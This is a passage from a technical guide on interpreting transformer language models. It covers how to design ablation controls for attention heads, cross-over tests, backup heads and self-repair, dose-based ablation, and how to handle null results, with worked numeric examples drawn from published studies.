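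To separate the two explanations, they measured how much each head attended to the previous token in general. They also moved the informative word further away, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and changed its part of speech. In the 14-million-parameter model, the candidate heads coped poorly with these changes, although ablating them impaired the model's ability to distinguish meanings. Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model were more robust. Comparing against more random heads would not have revealed this difference, because that comparison doesn't test what the chosen heads respond to.

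### Testing the heads on other tasks

The other tasks should include some that the model does about as well as the target task. At least one should share the target's format but require a different skill, and another should require the same skill in a different format. For the letter-repetition task, the first might use the same layout of letters and labels but ask whether the sequence contains a vowel. The second might show the same repetition patterns in words and ask for a yes-or-no answer. If removing the target heads damages only tasks with the same layout, those heads probably process the layout.

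Researchers should also run the random-head control on every task. Suppose removing the target heads lowers the score by 30 points on the target task and 5 on another. If removing random heads lowers the scores by 3 and 5 points, the drop on the other task is no larger than one would expect from removing any heads. If it lowers them by 3 and 0, the target heads affect both tasks, though they affect the target task much more.

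### The cross-over design

The strongest version combines rival heads with other tasks. It uses two sets of heads, A and B, and two tasks, a and b, with the prediction that A matters mainly for a and B mainly for b. Researchers remove each set on both tasks and calculate two differences:

gap on task a = fall on a without A − fall on a without B

gap on task b = fall on b without B − fall on b without A

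Both gaps should be clearly positive. With only two tasks, they are the same as Li and Subramani's specificity gaps. The table shows two possible outcomes, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Outcome 1: fall on a | Outcome 1: fall on b | Outcome 2: fall on a | Outcome 2: fall on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 30 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Set B | 5 | 25 | 5 | 4 |

In the first outcome, the gaps are 25 and 19 points, and each set mainly damages its own task. In the second, the gaps are 25 and −2. Set A's effects are the same in both outcomes, so it would beat a random control by the same margin. The second outcome could arise if A were simply more important than B and task a were easier to damage, but the first could not, because set B does more damage than set A on task b.

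Researchers can test whether the division between the two sets matters by pooling their heads, dividing them at random into two new sets of the same size, and calculating the gaps again. With ten heads in each set, there are 184,756 possible divisions, so a few hundred random ones are easy to obtain. For each division, researchers record the smaller of the two gaps. If this value is larger for the original division than for almost all the random ones, the difference between the sets is unlikely to be due to chance. This is a harder comparison than one with random heads, since all 20 heads may be active and important. If A and B come from different layers, however, researchers can't tell from this test whether the difference comes from the heads' functions or their depth, so they still need layer-matched random sets.

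Yin and Steinhardt found a partial cross-over between induction heads and FV heads by measuring both few-shot accuracy and how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. The second measure, which Olsson and colleagues had used in their work on induction heads, shows how much a model benefits from a longer context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this context measure more than removing FV heads did, while removing FV heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. But the difference on the context measure shrank as models grew, so the evidence for a separate role for induction heads is weakest in the largest models they tested.

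*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* identifies sets of heads for mathematics, programming, rhyming and swearing that would suit a fuller version of this test. Testing each set on all four skills gives 16 combinations per model, and the published results already cover the four that pair a set with its own skill. Measuring the other twelve would show whether removing each set does the most damage to the skill it was chosen for, and whether programming depends on the mathematics heads.

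## Heads that matter but show little effect when removed

Sometimes removing the target heads does no more damage than removing random ones. The target heads may contribute nothing, but it's also possible that the model gets the same information elsewhere or that later components compensate for their loss.

### Spare heads and opposing heads

Suppose four heads affect a model's score on a task. Heads A and B both find the right answer, and either one is enough to raise the score by 3. Head C raises it by 1, and head D lowers it by 1. If each letter equals 1 while the head is in place and 0 once it is gone,

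score = 3 × max(A, B) + C − D

| Heads removed | Score | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | −1 |
| C and D | 3 | 0 |

Removing head A or head B alone may barely change the score even though the model depends on them, which shows only when both are removed. Removing heads C and D together can also hide their effects, because each removal changes the score but the two changes cancel. A null result from removing heads one at a time should therefore be checked by removing them together, and a null result from removing a set should be checked by removing its members separately.

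Activation patching has the same weakness. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's measured effect includes its interactions with other components. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the John-and-Mary sentences, these interactions hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) sort heads into three roles in *Causal Head Gating*. Facilitating heads improve performance on the task, interfering heads worsen it, and irrelevant heads make almost no difference. To assign these roles, they multiply each head's output by a learned gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), keeping the model's weights fixed. They first train the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible, then continue training from those gates in two separate runs. One run slightly favors open gates and produces the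 values G⁺, and the other slightly favors closed gates and produces G⁻.

| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

In the four-head example, C's gate would stay open in both runs and D's would stay closed. A and B would both stay open under the pressure to open. Under the pressure to close, one of them could close without hurting performance, but the other would have to stay open. The method would then label one head facilitating and the other irrelevant, and a different random start could swap the labels.

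Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with ten random starts each and found that heads' labels changed a great deal between runs. On syntax questions, 68% to 73% of a model's heads were labelled facilitating in at least one run, but at most 1.5% were in all ten. Labels were steadier on mathematics, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in every run. They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

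Noise in training the gates could explain some of the variation, but not all of it. About 26% of heads were facilitating in a typical syntax run. If every run had picked its 26% at random, about 95% of heads would have been labelled facilitating at least once. The gates also shrink a head's output towards zero, so a facilitating head may supply only a constant that the model needs.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

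Later components can change what they do after an ablation. To measure this, researchers compare two effects of removing a head:

- The direct effect is the loss in the right answer's logit when every later component keeps its original output. It measures what the head itself adds to the final sum.
- The total effect is the loss when later components are free to respond. An ordinary ablation measures this.

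The difference between them is the self-repair:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, assuming the replacement output has no direct effect of its own. If the logit fell by 0.8 instead, the figure would be −0.3, because later components that depended on the head's output had also become less helpful. Some later components can compensate for the missing head while others become less helpful, so the figure is a net result.

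*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two toy models to illustrate different ways self-repair can arise. In both, an early component adds a signal of 1 to the output. In the first model, a later component subtracts whatever signal it receives, so the output is 0 with or without the early component. In the second, the later component adds the signal only when it is missing, so the output is always 1.

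Removing the early component has no effect in either model. This is a fair measure of the component's importance in the first model, because its contribution never reached the output. The result is misleading for the second model, because the intact model's answer came entirely from that component.

### From backup heads to measurements on ordinary text

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small's John-and-Mary circuit. Wang and colleagues found three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and eight backup name movers, which contribute more when the first three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, or 11%. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

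McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for, and resample-ablated one attention layer at a time. In some cases, a later attention layer increased its support for the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. MLPs in later layers, which had been lowering the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

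Self-repair does not require dropout, which trains a network to work with parts missing. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, but Chinchilla showed self-repair despite being trained without it. The Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers, however, which is a much larger disturbance than removing one head.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the repair in GPT-2 small to one head, 10.7. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. If an ablation removes the heads that predicted the repeated word, head 10.7 has less to suppress, and the word's score partly recovers.

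On the John-and-Mary sentences, the right answer is a repeated word, so head 10.7 makes the model less likely to predict it, and removing the head helps. On ordinary text, the head improves the model's predictions. So a label such as "interfering" applies only to the task on which researchers tested the head.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair comes from copy suppression by removing the name movers and recording how each later head's direct contribution changed. Head 10.7 and a second suppressing head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total change. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, so they attend to it more once the name movers are removed.

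All of this evidence came from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated individual heads in several model families to look for self-repair on ordinary text. For each head, they averaged the result over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

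They divided the self-repair into changes in later heads, changes in later MLPs and a change in the final normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, and dividing by a smaller factor S′ then enlarges everything that remains. When only the normalisation changes,

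change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The self-repair is therefore 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, normalisation would account for 0.15 under the first description and 0.09 under the second. They present the figure only as a rough guide.

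In the MLPs, a few neurons often did much of the repair. Many of them had been lowering the right answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, as copy-suppressing heads do. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They also mention that ablating induction heads doesn't seem to trigger self-repair, but they don't report a systematic test of this.

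In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured these sources of repair separately and compared models of different sizes. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in John-and-Mary sentences. When they zeroed ten of these heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the lost effect. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from normalisation.

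They then compared six Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and ended about 0.05 above its original score, while the 12-billion-parameter model remained about 0.38 below its own. One reason is that copy suppression had reduced the smaller model's original score by about 25% but the larger one's by only 5%, so the larger model had less suppression to release. Equally important heads could therefore seem unimportant in a small model and necessary in a large one, at least on this task.

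### Is the compensation already there?

Most of these studies compare an intact model with one that has lost a component entirely. Two measurements can't show whether the compensating components switch on at some point or respond gradually, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, removed a signal in steps. They argue that the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that their opposition weakens in proportion to how much of the signal is removed.

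They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer and otherwise identical wording. In every model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the evidence for the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to various values between their activation on the original statement and their activation on its partner. They call the position on this scale the dose, λ:

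- λ = 1 leaves the original activation in place.
- λ = 0 is halfway between the two activations and favours neither answer.
- λ = −1 inserts the partner's activation, which reverses the signal.

They then measured how much individual later parts of the model, mostly single neurons, supported the correct verdict. Their proposed law for the support from part r is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the support that does not depend on the altered neurons, and γ_r is the slope. A part with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it supports the answer less when the signal is stronger, while a part with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

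One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an own_r of about −0.22, averaged over true and false statements, and a slope of −0.73. Its support is −0.95 in the intact model, −0.22 when the signal is neutral and 0.51 when the signal is reversed. An ordinary ablation that happened to make the signal neutral would record a gain of 0.73 in the neuron's support. This might look as if the neuron had compensated for the ablation, although the same own_r and slope account for its support in all three cases.

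Of the 81 parts the altered neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten later heads from the published John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small, changing the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

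The figure of 68 is weaker support for a straight line than it seems, because the test behind it only checks whether the slope is zero. A better test fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the results at two more. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them better, so the true response is slightly curved. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

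The scope is also narrow, because the main experiment covers one kind of question with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. In GPT-2 small, the result depends heavily on the measurement from the intact model. Without it, two of the ten heads no longer pass the test, and one head passes even though it comes too early to receive the altered signal.

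### Where the two accounts disagree

Rushing and Nanda describe self-repair as noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, while Ahmad and colleagues propose one that is present before any ablation. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. The straight lines describe averages over hundreds of prompts, so the effect could still vary widely from token to token.

The estimates for normalisation also differ. Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The lower figure doesn't show that normalisation is unimportant in ordinary ablations, because removing a head often shortens the residual stream, while their method of swapping a neuron's activation for the one from a partner statement doesn't necessarily do so.

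The deeper disagreement is about what backup heads do in the intact model. Gong and colleagues treat them as dormant until the name movers fail, but Ahmad and colleagues say they already oppose the answer. A negative slope doesn't show which view is right, because a dormant head can have one too. For example, a head with own_r = 0.13 and γ_r = −0.13 would follow the linear law exactly, contributing 0.13 − 0.13 = 0 in the intact model and 0.13 once the signal was neutral. To show that a head opposes the answer in the intact model, researchers need its total at λ = 1 to be negative, as it is for the Gemma neuron.

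There is strong evidence that copy-suppressing heads already lower the score of the right name before any ablation. In GPT-2 XL, however, Gupta and colleagues found that these heads accounted for only about a third of the repair.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that ordinary ablations give an uncontrolled dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a statement and 3 on its partner, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the activation to zero moves it four steps below neutral, which corresponds to λ = −4. Later components receive an exaggerated signal for the wrong answer, and their response may be poor evidence of how they handle missing information. Even mean ablation of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small gave a λ outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of the prompt pairs.

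### What to do about a null result

Researchers should first check that the ablation worked, by confirming that the heads' outputs changed and that the score is measured later in the model than those heads. Some of Kendiukhov's Geneformer ablations probably came too late to affect the score. It also helps to run the same code on a head that other work has shown to matter. If removing that head has no effect either, the code or the measure is probably at fault.

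The next step is to work out how large an effect the test could have missed. If the effect of removal has a standard deviation of s across n independent examples, the smallest average effect that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × s / √n

If the effect of removing a head has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across examples, the smallest average effect that a test on 100 examples can reliably detect is about 0.14 nats. A study of that size that reported "no significant effect" could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 nats. With 2,500 examples, the smallest detectable effect is 0.028 nats. A confidence interval gives the same kind of information, so reporting −0.08 to 0.12 nats is much more useful than reporting "no effect".

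More examples don't reduce the spread of the random-head control, however. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, about 5% of random groups had average effects above 0.113 nats. A target group with a real effect of 0.08 nats would not have stood out from the random groups, no matter how many prompts she used. She could then conclude that the heads matter no more than many others, but not that they do nothing.

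#### Removing suspected backups

If the test was sensitive enough, researchers can look for backup heads that take over when the target heads are removed. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing every other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the target heads. A backup should have a larger effect the second time. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by this increase placed a documented backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when ranking by ordinary single ablation. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method ranked the backups no better than chance.

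This success partly reflects agreement between similar methods, because researchers originally identified the backups by how they changed when the name movers were removed. For a new task, researchers should find the backups on different data from the data they use for the final test, just as they should when choosing target heads.

Let T be the target heads and B the suspected backups. Removing both sets also removes whatever B normally contributes, so the quantity to report is

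effect of T without backups = effect of (T and B) − effect of B

In the four-head example, the effect of removing A when its backup is already gone is 3 − 0 = 3. The control removes B and random heads instead of B and T. If removing random heads also does great damage once B is missing, the model has become fragile in general, and the result is weak evidence about T.

Researchers can also hold the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact run. This keeps the backups' normal contribution but stops them from responding to the removal of other heads. When Gong and colleagues did this after removing the name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. This is more direct evidence of compensation than removing both sets of heads, because any extra damage comes from blocking the backups' response.

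#### Direct effects and sufficiency

A head's direct effect on a logit difference is the dot product of its output with the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one, using the intact model's normalisation. If the direct effect is large but the total effect of removing the head is close to zero, later components are offsetting the loss. Researchers can identify them by measuring each later component's contribution before and after the ablation. For example, a component that goes from −0.4 to −0.1 and one that goes from 0 to 0.3 both offset 0.3 of the loss. The first had been opposing the right answer, and only the second, which had been dormant, is a backup in the usual sense.

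A head with a small direct effect may still matter. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers in Chinchilla had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they worked through later layers. Similarly, the head that passes information to an induction head affects the output through that induction head.

Finally, researchers can test whether the heads are sufficient, by activation patching or by ablating other heads instead. In the four-head example, A restores the full 3 points when B is missing, which removing A alone would not show. To find such heads without a hypothesis, Nam and colleagues fit their gates 10 or 20 times and take each head's highest facilitation score, so a head counts if it belongs to any of the sufficient sets they find.

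A sufficiency test shows what a head can do, but the intact model may not use that ability. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups also began copying names. The backups already had this ability, but in the intact model the main name movers had usually copied the names first.
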